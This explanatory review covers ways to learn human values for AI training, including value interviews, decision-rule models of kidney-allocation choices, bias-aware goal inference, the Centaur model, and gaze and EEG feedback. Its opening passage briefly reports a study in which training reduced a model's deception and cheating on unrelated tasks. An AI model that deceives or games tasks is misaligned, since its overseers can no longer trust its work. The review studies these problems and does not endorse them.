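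Broad improvements are also possible without explanatory documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests, it did better than a model given the same amount of training. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating on unrelated tasks. This is a strong point in favour of learning from behaviour, but the researchers had to decide which traits to reward, and a label that records only which answer won doesn't identify those traits.

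The wording of a value is also a poor guide to what training on it will do. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one value at a time and measured changes in others. The effect of training on one value on another had a correlation of only 0.05 with how similar their descriptions were, compared with 0.45 for how similar the model's internal activity was when applying them. Developers therefore need to test what a model learns from an explanation, even when the explanation seems clear to people.

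### Interviewing people about their values

A developer can ask people what they look for in a good answer, rather than why they chose a particular one. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, when someone picks a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while needing one that is open is only practical.

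This is more specific than asking people to name their values. Suppose a Christian girl asks an AI whether to have an abortion. "Freedom" and "tradition" give the AI little guidance on how to answer. One participant's criterion was whether the AI could help the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy, and another's was whether it could help her find people with more life experience who could offer perspective. A judge can check an answer against both criteria, and one answer could satisfy both. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe this approach as treating values as "attentional policies", which guide what someone pays attention to when choosing.

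The method has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews people about what an AI should consider when answering a particular question, and writes their criteria on "values cards".
2. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which is wiser for that situation.
3. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", which links each card to those that people consider wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these women as experts.

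These results show that people liked the process, but not that the cards describe how those people choose. The researchers left training a model on the graph for later work, so the study can't show whether such a model would behave better. Participants said the interview gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them. It may have helped them recognize a value they already had or form a new one, perhaps in words the chatbot suggested.

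An interviewer can test people's criteria by asking them to choose. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people first said which facts about patients should matter in deciding who gets a kidney. They then chose between two patients who differed in only two of those facts, and explained their reasoning.

### How well do people know why they chose?

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which was the best quality. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. People explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them.

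Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what caused their judgments, so they offer a plausible cause. In some of their studies, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. The people in Wu's study who justified answers they had rejected may have been doing something similar. An annotator could therefore sincerely say they chose an answer for its accuracy when its length or position caused the choice.

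But the stocking experiment was an unusually hard test. Because the stockings were identical, any explanation based on their quality had to be wrong. Two AI answers usually differ in ways that people can see and describe, such as one being rude.

How researchers ask for reasons also matters. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can report what they are thinking during a task more accurately than they can explain it later. A 2011 review of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, while having to explain themselves changed their performance. An annotator who mutters "that link looks official" gives useful evidence of what they noticed, but asking them to justify every choice might change which answers they choose.

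Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski defend self-reports more broadly in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024). They argue that asking people is usually more reliable and predicts their behaviour better than implicit measures, which infer attitudes indirectly, for example from how quickly someone sorts words. *Pressured to be proud?* quotes their view that there is "no empirical evidence" that implicit measures capture attitudes people are unaware of.

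Self-reports and indirect measures often disagree. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* found that people's reports of their needs for achievement, affiliation and power agreed little with indirect measures of the same needs. This might mean that people lack insight into their motives, but *Same same, but different*, a study of tests for mental biases, points out that such disagreement can also arise because the indirect tests are unreliable or measure something more general than the questions do.

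According to *A consideration of what is meant by automaticity*, self-reports seem better at predicting reflective behaviour, and implicit measures at predicting spontaneous behaviour. If this holds for annotators, their stated reasons should be more informative about a careful comparison of legal advice than about a thumbs-up given in passing.

Most of this research is about attitudes and motives, not the causes of a particular choice. Someone can know that they like sheer stockings and still be wrong about why they picked the pair on the right.

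### Reasons that cause a choice and reasons people endorse

People can make a choice for a reason they wouldn't defend, and they can also defend a reason that had no effect on what they chose. The table gives some examples.

| Reason | Did it cause the choice? | Would the person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The stockings were on the right | Yes | No |
| The stockings seemed sheerer, says someone who likes sheer stockings | Probably not | Yes |
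| The eggs seemed to come from hens that live outdoors | Yes | Yes, but it rests on a false belief |
| The hens' welfare, says a shopper who doesn't care but wants to seem kind | No | No |

To train a model that people would approve of in new situations, developers mainly need the reasons people endorse. Even a made-up explanation of a choice can accurately describe what someone wants. If a shopper picks the pair of stockings on the right and says she chose it because it was sheer, a shopping assistant should look for sheer stockings, even though the pair's position better explains her choice.

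Developers also need to know what caused annotators' choices to decide how to interpret the labels they already have. Asking annotators why they chose an answer is often a poor way to find out. Developers can learn more by swapping the order of two answers or shortening one, then seeing whether annotators choose differently.

People know more about what they endorse than their labels show, but developers should still test the reasons they give. If an annotator prefers an answer because it "cites sources" but changes their mind after learning that the links are dead, the model should learn to value sources that readers can check.

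## Can a person's decision rule be learned from their choices?

When people explain a choice, they often describe a rule, such as picking whoever has waited longest. Researchers can collect the kinds of rules people describe, then look for the one that best fits a particular person's choices. Separating a person's goals from their mistakes using only their behaviour requires assumptions about how people choose. This approach bases those assumptions on research into how people make decisions.

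### How people chose between kidney patients

The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* are a good source of such rules. The researchers asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets policy for allocating kidneys. Each person first judged a pair of patients tailored to them, and then everyone judged the same two pairs. The profiles gave each patient's expected years of life gained, dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity level, working hours after the transplant and serious past crimes. People in an earlier study had often changed their minds about the two shared pairs, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

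Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise adjusted the numbers before weighing them. Three considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many. One explained that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list.

People also combined the facts in different ways. Some let the most important fact decide, while others counted points, which psychologists call tallying. One participant gave one patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the other patient two, for working hours and time on the waiting list. When the researchers described five strategies, many participants said giving each fact a weight was closest to what they had done, but they could only say which weights were larger.

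Many AI models of moral judgment assume a linear score, in which every extra dependent adds the same number of points. Such a score can't describe someone who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. Suppose this person gives 10 points for having any dependents and 1 point for each year of life gained. A straight line fitted to their points for zero to four dependents rises by 2 points per dependent, although they give 10 points for the first dependent and none for the rest.

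| Patients | Person's choice | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A has 1 dependent and would gain 10 years; B has 4 and would gain 6 | A, by 20 points to 16 | B, by 14 points to 12 |
| C has no dependents and would gain 10 years; D has 1 and would gain 5 | D, by 15 points to 10 | C, by 10 points to 7 |

No weight lets the linear model get both choices right. If a year of life is worth 1 point, a dependent would have to be worth less than 1.33 points for the first choice and more than 5 for the second.

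### Learning a separate rule for each fact

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a model that can learn such thresholds. It divides a decision into two steps. An editing rule first turns each fact about a patient into points. It might ignore the fact, apply a threshold, or give less for each additional year. A second rule then combines the points and compares the two patients. In the simplest version,

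score(A) = h₁(A's dependents) + h₂(A's years gained) + …

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where h₁ and h₂ are the editing rules and σ is an S-shaped curve. If σ is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that people can read. In the example above, h₁ would be 0 for no dependents and 10 for any other number.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms, which are conditions that a person's choices should satisfy:

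- Complementarity: the order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- Weak transitivity: the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C together determine the chance of choosing A over C.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient against whom the person would choose the first with that probability.
- Noninteractive compositionality: the effect of changing two facts about a patient follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

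Together, the first three axioms imply that every patient has a single score and that the probability of picking one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, if σ is logistic and a person picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, they must pick A over C 88% of the time. The fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate editing rules. A weaker version lets these rules depend on context, so that years of life might count only for patients without dependents. If every editing rule is also a straight line, the result is the ordinary linear model.

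Weak transitivity implies a single underlying score when combined with the first and third axioms, although Cousins and colleagues say that it doesn't assume one and call their axioms weaker than the classical ones. The implied score rules out some of the strategies that people described in the interviews. For example, one participant put years of life first but looked at dependents if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years. Ana would gain 10 years and has no dependents, Ben would gain 8 and has one, and Carl would gain 6 and has two. This person would choose Ben over Ana, Carl over Ben, and Ana over Carl, a cycle that no set of scores can produce.

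### Does the model predict choices better?

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on two existing studies in which people had judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. After cleaning, one study had 15 people with about 383 choices each, and the other had 40 people with about 330 each. The researchers also simulated five people who followed known rules, with 1,000 choices each. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest.

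| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules with a logistic curve | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

With real people, the model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the linear model. Its advantage was larger with simulated people, but most of them used rules that suited it. It was no more accurate than the other models for the simulated person who counted how many facts favoured each patient, a rule that can also produce circular preferences. Patients in the studies with real people had at most two dependents, so those studies never tested a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with four.

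The stronger argument for the model is that people can read what it has learned. One simulated person gave a point to patients who had waited more than six years, and the fitted curve rose at about six years. In the model fitted to one real participant's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and years of life counted only when a patient had no dependents. This model predicted 78% of the participant's choices, and the linear model predicted 76%. The researchers checked these rules against the participant's choices but not against the participant's own account, so the participant may have used different rules.

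### Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

Editing rules describe how someone weighs facts but don't identify which choices were mistakes. Other researchers have built particular kinds of mistake into their models so that they can infer what a person wants even from choices that include those mistakes.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled false beliefs and temptation. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward of value U that is d minutes away feels worth

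U / (1 + d).

Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 18 to someone and a doughnut shop on the way is worth 10. At the start, the café is five minutes away and feels worth 3, while the doughnuts are three minutes away and feel worth 2.5, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts feel worth 10 and the café, now two minutes away, feels worth 6, so the person goes in for doughnuts. Someone who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

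The method considers many possible people with different tastes, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and calculates how likely each would be to act as the observed person did:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

In one test, an agent chose doughnuts on two trips and took a long route to the café on a third. A model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% chance that the agent preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that left temptation out inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% said the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The test shows only whether the model agrees with human observers, because the agent was a drawing on a grid and had no real preferences to check either answer against.

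People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that look only a few steps ahead, act, then plan again. This is a resource-rational approach, which assumes that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. In one puzzle, an agent uses its only key to get closer to a blue gem, then finds that it needs two more keys to reach the gem. The model infers that the agent wanted the blue gem but planned badly, whereas an observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that the agent never wanted it.

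The model's guesses about the agent's goal had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed perfect planning with random slips. The method also identified the goals of five real players fairly well. Three quarters of the way through, its best guess was right 79% of the time when there were three possible gems and 73% of the time in a game with five possible words.

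But the researchers had to list the possible goals in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reduces this problem by generating possible goals from what the agent has done so far. If someone puts a block marked "i" on one marked "n", the method might suggest that they are spelling "pink".

People's mistakes can even make their goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away, whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An overoptimistic person heads for the one they prefer despite the risk.

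### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers who specify people's mistakes in advance may choose the wrong ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn how a person plans, using a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either to know the person's goals in some tasks or to assume that the person acts close to optimally.

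They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation and some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward an agent obtained by acting on the goals each method inferred.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained to assume optimal behaviour | 67% |
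| Neural network trained to assume that better actions are more likely | 80% |
| Neural network that learned from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Neural network that started from optimal behaviour, then learned | 85% to 86% |
| Neural network that learned without either kind of help | About zero |
| Exact calculation that assumed nearly optimal behaviour | 72% |

Learning the planner therefore beat assuming the wrong one, but only when the method had known goals or a sensible starting point. The network was also an imperfect planner. For a simulated person who acted optimally, the exact calculation obtained 98% of the maximum reward, while the network that learned from known goals obtained 87%. The exact calculation also did well with most kinds of bias, but fell to 9% for some simulated people who made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, methods should combine learning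 with what psychologists know about human biases.

Developers using RLHF could try something similar by having annotators compare answers to questions where a program can check which is right. If the annotators want accurate answers, developers could learn something about their planner from their mistakes on these questions. But people who are fooled by a confident tone in an arithmetic answer may not make the same mistake when judging an apology. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

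### Models that predict choices without stating a rule

Another option is to train a large model to predict people's choices without stating the rule behind them. According to Cousins and colleagues, Peterson and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to test theories of how people choose between gambles. The tests showed how well each theory fit but offered no way to learn an individual's rule.

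Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Centaur*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices. The resulting model, Centaur, assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices new participants made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. It also beat them on a familiar experiment with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships.

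Researchers disagree about whether this success shows that Centaur makes its predictions by the same process people use to choose. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it models behaviour without cognition. Established theories of the mind rule out some behaviour, such as remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that behaviour as readily as people's actual behaviour, so its accuracy doesn't explain why people behave as they do. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur is given a written description of each experiment, while the original participants may have seen pictures or had to respond to timed signals.

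*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism. Some evidence suggests that Centaur works differently from people. Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

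A model that predicts people's choices can be useful even if it doesn't reach them the way people do. Musslick (2025) compares such models to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. This is a good defence of using Centaur to plan experiments, but inferring values takes more than accurate prediction, as the smart pantry example showed.

But Centaur can help researchers find a rule. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them good or bad. Some experts were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues prompted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people picked the product with more good ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The table compares the models by a score that penalises poor predictions and extra parameters,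 so lower is better.

| Model of the choices | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's rule | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Revised rule | 71.7 |

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and DeepSeek-R1's rule did not. In all of them, people had picked a product that had fewer good ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore revised the rule to take a weighted average of the two considerations instead of using one only to break ties. The revised rule predicts about as well as Centaur and can be written in one readable sentence.

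### Different rules that lead to the same choices

Even a readable rule that predicts a person's choices perfectly may not be the rule they used. Suppose patients have up to two dependents and would gain between one and three decades of life. One person always picks the patient with more dependents and uses decades only to break ties. Another gives each patient 3 points per dependent and 1 point per decade, and picks the higher total. They agree on every pair, because the largest difference in decades is worth 2 points, which is less than the 3 points for one dependent.

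The two people would disagree if a patient with no dependents could gain five decades and a patient with one dependent could gain one decade. The person who counts points would pick the first patient, by 5 points to 4, and the other person would pick the second. Researchers can therefore separate some rules by designing pairs of patients for which the rules lead to different choices. This works only for rules that someone has thought of, and only if such a pair exists.

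Evans and colleagues address this problem by giving each of several explanations a probability. For example, an agent who takes a long route to the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. People who had no other information about the agent offered both explanations, and both were plausible under the model. An assistant that considered both could ask which was right before recommending a restaurant.

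Knowing the rule also doesn't show whether it is a mistake. The participant who ignored the number of dependents had a moral reason. Someone else might ignore it because comparing six facts at once is tiring, and might prefer to count every child if they had more time. The two people's choices and fitted curves would be identical, so a developer would have to ask them, or give them more time and see whether they chose differently.

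### Rules that change with the situation

People don't always apply the same rule. In the kidney interviews, one participant gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the conversation. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of a patient's quality of life.

In Cousins and colleagues' model, one fact about a patient can change how the other facts count. The model can therefore represent someone who considers years of life only for patients without dependents. It can't represent the participant who looked at how similar the two patients were, because it scores each patient separately. Allowing more context would help with some cases, but the model would have more to learn from the same choices.

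Centaur is more flexible because it reads the whole experiment, including the participant's earlier choices, before predicting the next one. It can adjust its predictions when a person starts choosing differently, but the adjusted predictions wouldn't show whether the person had learned something, become tired or changed their mind about what matters.

### How many choices are enough?

A model that assumes the right kind of rule needs fewer examples. When Cousins and colleagues trained models on between 10 and 100 choices, their own became accurate with fewer choices than the others, especially when the choices came from simulated people. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of simulated person, far more than most people could provide.

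*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that uncertain decisions can reveal more about how someone weighs different mistakes than clear-cut ones. For example, nearly all doctors would make the same choices for patients who are almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy. But a doctor who starts treating at a 20% chance of illness probably considers a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper also proves that uncertain decisions can identify the exact preferences even of people who decide imperfectly.

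AI answers are harder to model than kidney patients, who can be described with a short list of facts. A developer would first have to choose features to describe each answer, as Sharma and colleagues did with 23 features in their study of sycophancy. A few hundred labels from one annotator would probably not be enough to learn 23 editing rules and how they affect one another. Developers could combine labels from many annotators, but the result might describe nobody. If half the annotators cared only whether an answer cited any sources and the other half counted the sources, the fitted curve would fall somewhere between the two rules.

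## Can eye movements and brain activity show what people value?

When choosing which patient should get a kidney, someone who uses years of life only to break ties can make the same choices as someone who adds up points for every fact about each patient. A researcher could tell them apart by covering each fact with a card, because only the person adding up points would always lift every card.

Psychologists have used such information boards since the 1970s, and later replaced the cards with boxes on a screen that open when the mouse passes over them. In a 1976 study by the psychologist John Payne, people chose between apartments. With two apartments, they tended to look up the same facts about both. With six or twelve, they dropped some after seeing very little about them. Researchers often summarise a search with the index

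(moves within an option − moves between options) / (moves within an option + moves between options),

where a move between options counts only if the person looks at the same fact about each. Someone who reads everything about one apartment before turning to the next scores close to 1. Someone who compares all the rents and then all the sizes scores close to −1.

A similar record could answer some questions about preference labels. If an annotator preferred an answer with a broken web link but never opened the link, they probably didn't know it was broken. The record wouldn't show how much the link mattered to them, because people can look at information and then ignore it. Lifting cards also takes effort, so people using an information board may look up fewer facts than they would read on an open page, which can change their choice.

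### Following people's eyes

An eye tracker records where a person looks on a screen. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people make 60 choices each between two AI-generated images and rate their confidence in each choice. At first, people looked at both images about equally. About a second before they pressed a key to choose, their gaze began to shift towards the image they were going to pick, and by the key press they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

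The image a person looked at last predicted their choice 76% of the time. Other gaze measurements predicted 68% of choices without using that last look, because people looked at the chosen image slightly longer and returned to it more often. Predicting the choice adds little for a developer, who already has it on record. Information about confidence is more useful, since most training data leave it out. People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The table shows how well different measurements separated confident decisions from uncertain ones.

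| Evidence | Decisions classified correctly | Chance of ranking a confident decision above an uncertain one |
|---|---|---|
| None; always guess "uncertain" | 55.0% | 50% |
| Response time | 58.1% | 66% |
| All gaze measurements | 62.4% | 67% |
| Number of switches between images | 66.1% | 70% |

The last column suggests that gaze has only a small advantage over response time. Asking people how confident they are also costs less than using an eye tracker. Gaze might still help when asking would interrupt the work, or when people report high confidence in almost every choice, as one participant did in 59 of 60.

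Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected rougher data from ordinary computers. In their study, 59 online workers asked AI models about topics they had chosen, while a webcam estimated where they were looking and the website tracked their mouse. In 695 of the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side.

| Information used | Choices predicted |
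|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55.5% |
| All the measurements, including gaze and mouse | 60.7% |
| The 50 most useful measurements | 64.2% |
| The same, without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same, without the mouse | 60.9% |

The researchers picked the 50 measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested on, so the 64.2% figure may be too high. The 60.7% figure doesn't have this problem. Mouse data was informative partly because scrolling through long answers showed how far people read, and they tended to finish the answers they liked.

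Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and had an AI judge score the results out of 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding the noisy gaze data from webcams reduced the gain to 0.19. The workers' own labels raised the score by only 0.11, but they were used with a different training method because they didn't include a measure of confidence.

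This is some evidence that traces of behaviour can improve on preference labels alone. But the model can score an answer only if it has traces from someone reading that answer. RLHF depends on scoring answers that nobody has read, which an ordinary reward model can do.

### Predicting gaze from the text

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) avoided the cost of eye tracking by predicting gaze. It used existing models, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, to estimate how long a reader would look at each word of an AI's answer. A reward model received these estimates along with the text. With one version of the language model Llama 3, accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

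Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method. People reading from left to right take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right. The researchers therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, and let training set how far it spread in each direction. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.7% in one setting and from 70.3% to 71.9% in another. The spread was usually wider on the right, as in human reading, though it varied a lot between training runs.

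Lee and colleagues begin from the observation that a label omits how a person processed the answers. Predicted gaze doesn't restore this information. It depends only on the text, so it is identical for an annotator who read every word and one who skipped the second page. In terms of probability,

P(choice | text, predicted gaze) = P(choice | text).

The accuracy gains are useful, but they come from helping a fairly small reward model make better use of the text, perhaps by pointing it to words that readers in general dwell on. They don't show how the annotators who gave the labels made their decisions.

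### Turning brain activity into a reward

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes on the scalp that large groups of brain cells produce together. It can time brain activity to within milliseconds but can't locate it exactly, and blinks and muscle movements distort the signal. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the skull to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow brain activity by about five to seven seconds. It locates activity better than EEG and tolerates more movement.

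Several research teams use an EEG pattern called an error-related potential, which appears shortly after someone notices a mistake, whether their own or a robot's. The pattern is involuntary, so a person can give feedback just by watching.

To use any of these signals, researchers train a decoder, a program that learns from labelled recordings to estimate a person's mental state from new ones. Suppose a decoder estimates a probability p that the person has just seen a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turned this into a reward for a robot with the formula

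total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p),

where α is the weight given to the brain signal. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the robot loses 0.09 points. If p is 0.1, it gains 0.12. The robot therefore gets feedback on each movement and doesn't have to wait until it completes the task.

### Training robots with recorded reactions

Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. The brain signals came from a public dataset of EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot act.

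| Weight of the brain signal, α | Successful attempts | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Giving the brain signal a moderate weight helped, but a heavy weight made the robot so cautious that it finished fewer tasks than it did without the signal. This makes sense because a robot can avoid apparent mistakes without ever delivering the object. The results varied widely, and the best success rate had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points.

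*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used the same recordings in a similar task. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, compared with 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward and none with a reward based only on task completion and collisions. The heaviest weight tested, 0.7, worked best here, so the right weight seems to depend on the set-up.

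The 12 people had never seen the simulated arm, so they can't have had an opinion of its movements. The researchers' software had to match the recorded reactions to the movements. These experiments show that a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, but they don't test whether it learned what the people watching would have wanted.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird while fNIRS recorded brain activity behind their foreheads. Decoders then estimated whether the robot or game character was performing well. The table gives their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.50.

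| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people, after calibration with some of their own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot arm | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Watching the lunar lander | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Watching Flappy Bird | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The decoders therefore worked moderately well for familiar people and barely at all for new ones. Participants also described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as boring, which may have weakened the signal. An earlier report on the experiment, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gave higher scores, about 77% for two levels of performance and 72% for three, compared with averages of 67% and 46% in the later paper.

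*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot. Adding the decoded signal to the robot's reward made almost no difference. The signal helped a little when used to choose which past attempts the robot learned from most often, and helped more when used to adjust the robot's estimates of how good each action was. These gains shrank when the researchers deliberately added errors to the signal, so the gains did depend on it.

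The decoder learned to predict how close each action was to what a nearly optimal program would do. The researchers acknowledge that this may differ from what the participant thought of the action. If someone disliked an efficient grab because it looked rough, the grab would still have counted as good in the training data.

### Decoding satisfaction with images

The 2026 experiment closest to RLHF did ask participants for their own judgments. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people who each judged 130 AI-generated images. For each image, participants read the prompt for five seconds, saw the prompt and image together for three seconds, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied.

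The best decoder matched these answers 80.7% of the time, using brain activity from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. The decoder probably wasn't just detecting preparation to move a finger, because that window ended before the press and electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed little.

The researchers then used the decoder to improve images. When the decoder estimated that a person was dissatisfied, an AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator generated a new image, up to five times. The share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL, an older image generator.

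These figures compare the first image with the last, so they don't isolate the brain signal's contribution. For a rough calculation, suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time and each new image is as likely to satisfy the person as the first one was.

| Image generator | First image satisfactory | Expected after decoding and retrying | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 10% | 28% |

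For GPT-4o, repeated attempts and an 80% accurate decoder could account for most of the improvement. For Stable Diffusion XL, the rewritten prompts must have made the images considerably better, and a system can rewrite prompts without EEG. A better comparison would include a version that always rewrote the prompt and another that let people press a button to request a new image.

Zhang and colleagues have a good reason not to replace the system with a button. They designed it for people who can't speak or move easily, such as some people with motor neurone disease, for whom even a slow and imperfect way to say yes or no could be very valuable. However, all ten people in the EEG dataset were healthy, and the decoder learned from button presses that many of the intended users couldn't make.

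### Does the decoder find anything beneath the label?

A perfect decoder for this experiment would reproduce every button press, so it would provide the same information as the labels. The actual decoder disagreed with the button presses about one time in five. If those disagreements were random errors, its output would only be a noisier version of the labels. Brain activity can in principle distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, but a decoder trained to predict the behaviour doesn't use it for that.

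The selection of trials makes the problem worse. Participants rated each image twice in a row, and the researchers removed trials in which the two ratings differed, because ambivalence doesn't produce a clear signal. This excludes the cases in which a label is least reliable and more evidence would be most useful, though it is sensible for building a communication device.

The decoder could still become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose people who are satisfied with an image press the wrong button 5% of the time. If nothing in their earlier brain activity predicts these slips, the decoder will learn what satisfaction usually looks like, and its predictions may be right where some of the labels are wrong. This works only for random errors. One of the study's prompts asked for seven ice cubes and three coins. Someone who miscounts the ice cubes may be satisfied with an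 image that doesn't match the prompt, and their brain activity will probably reflect that satisfaction.

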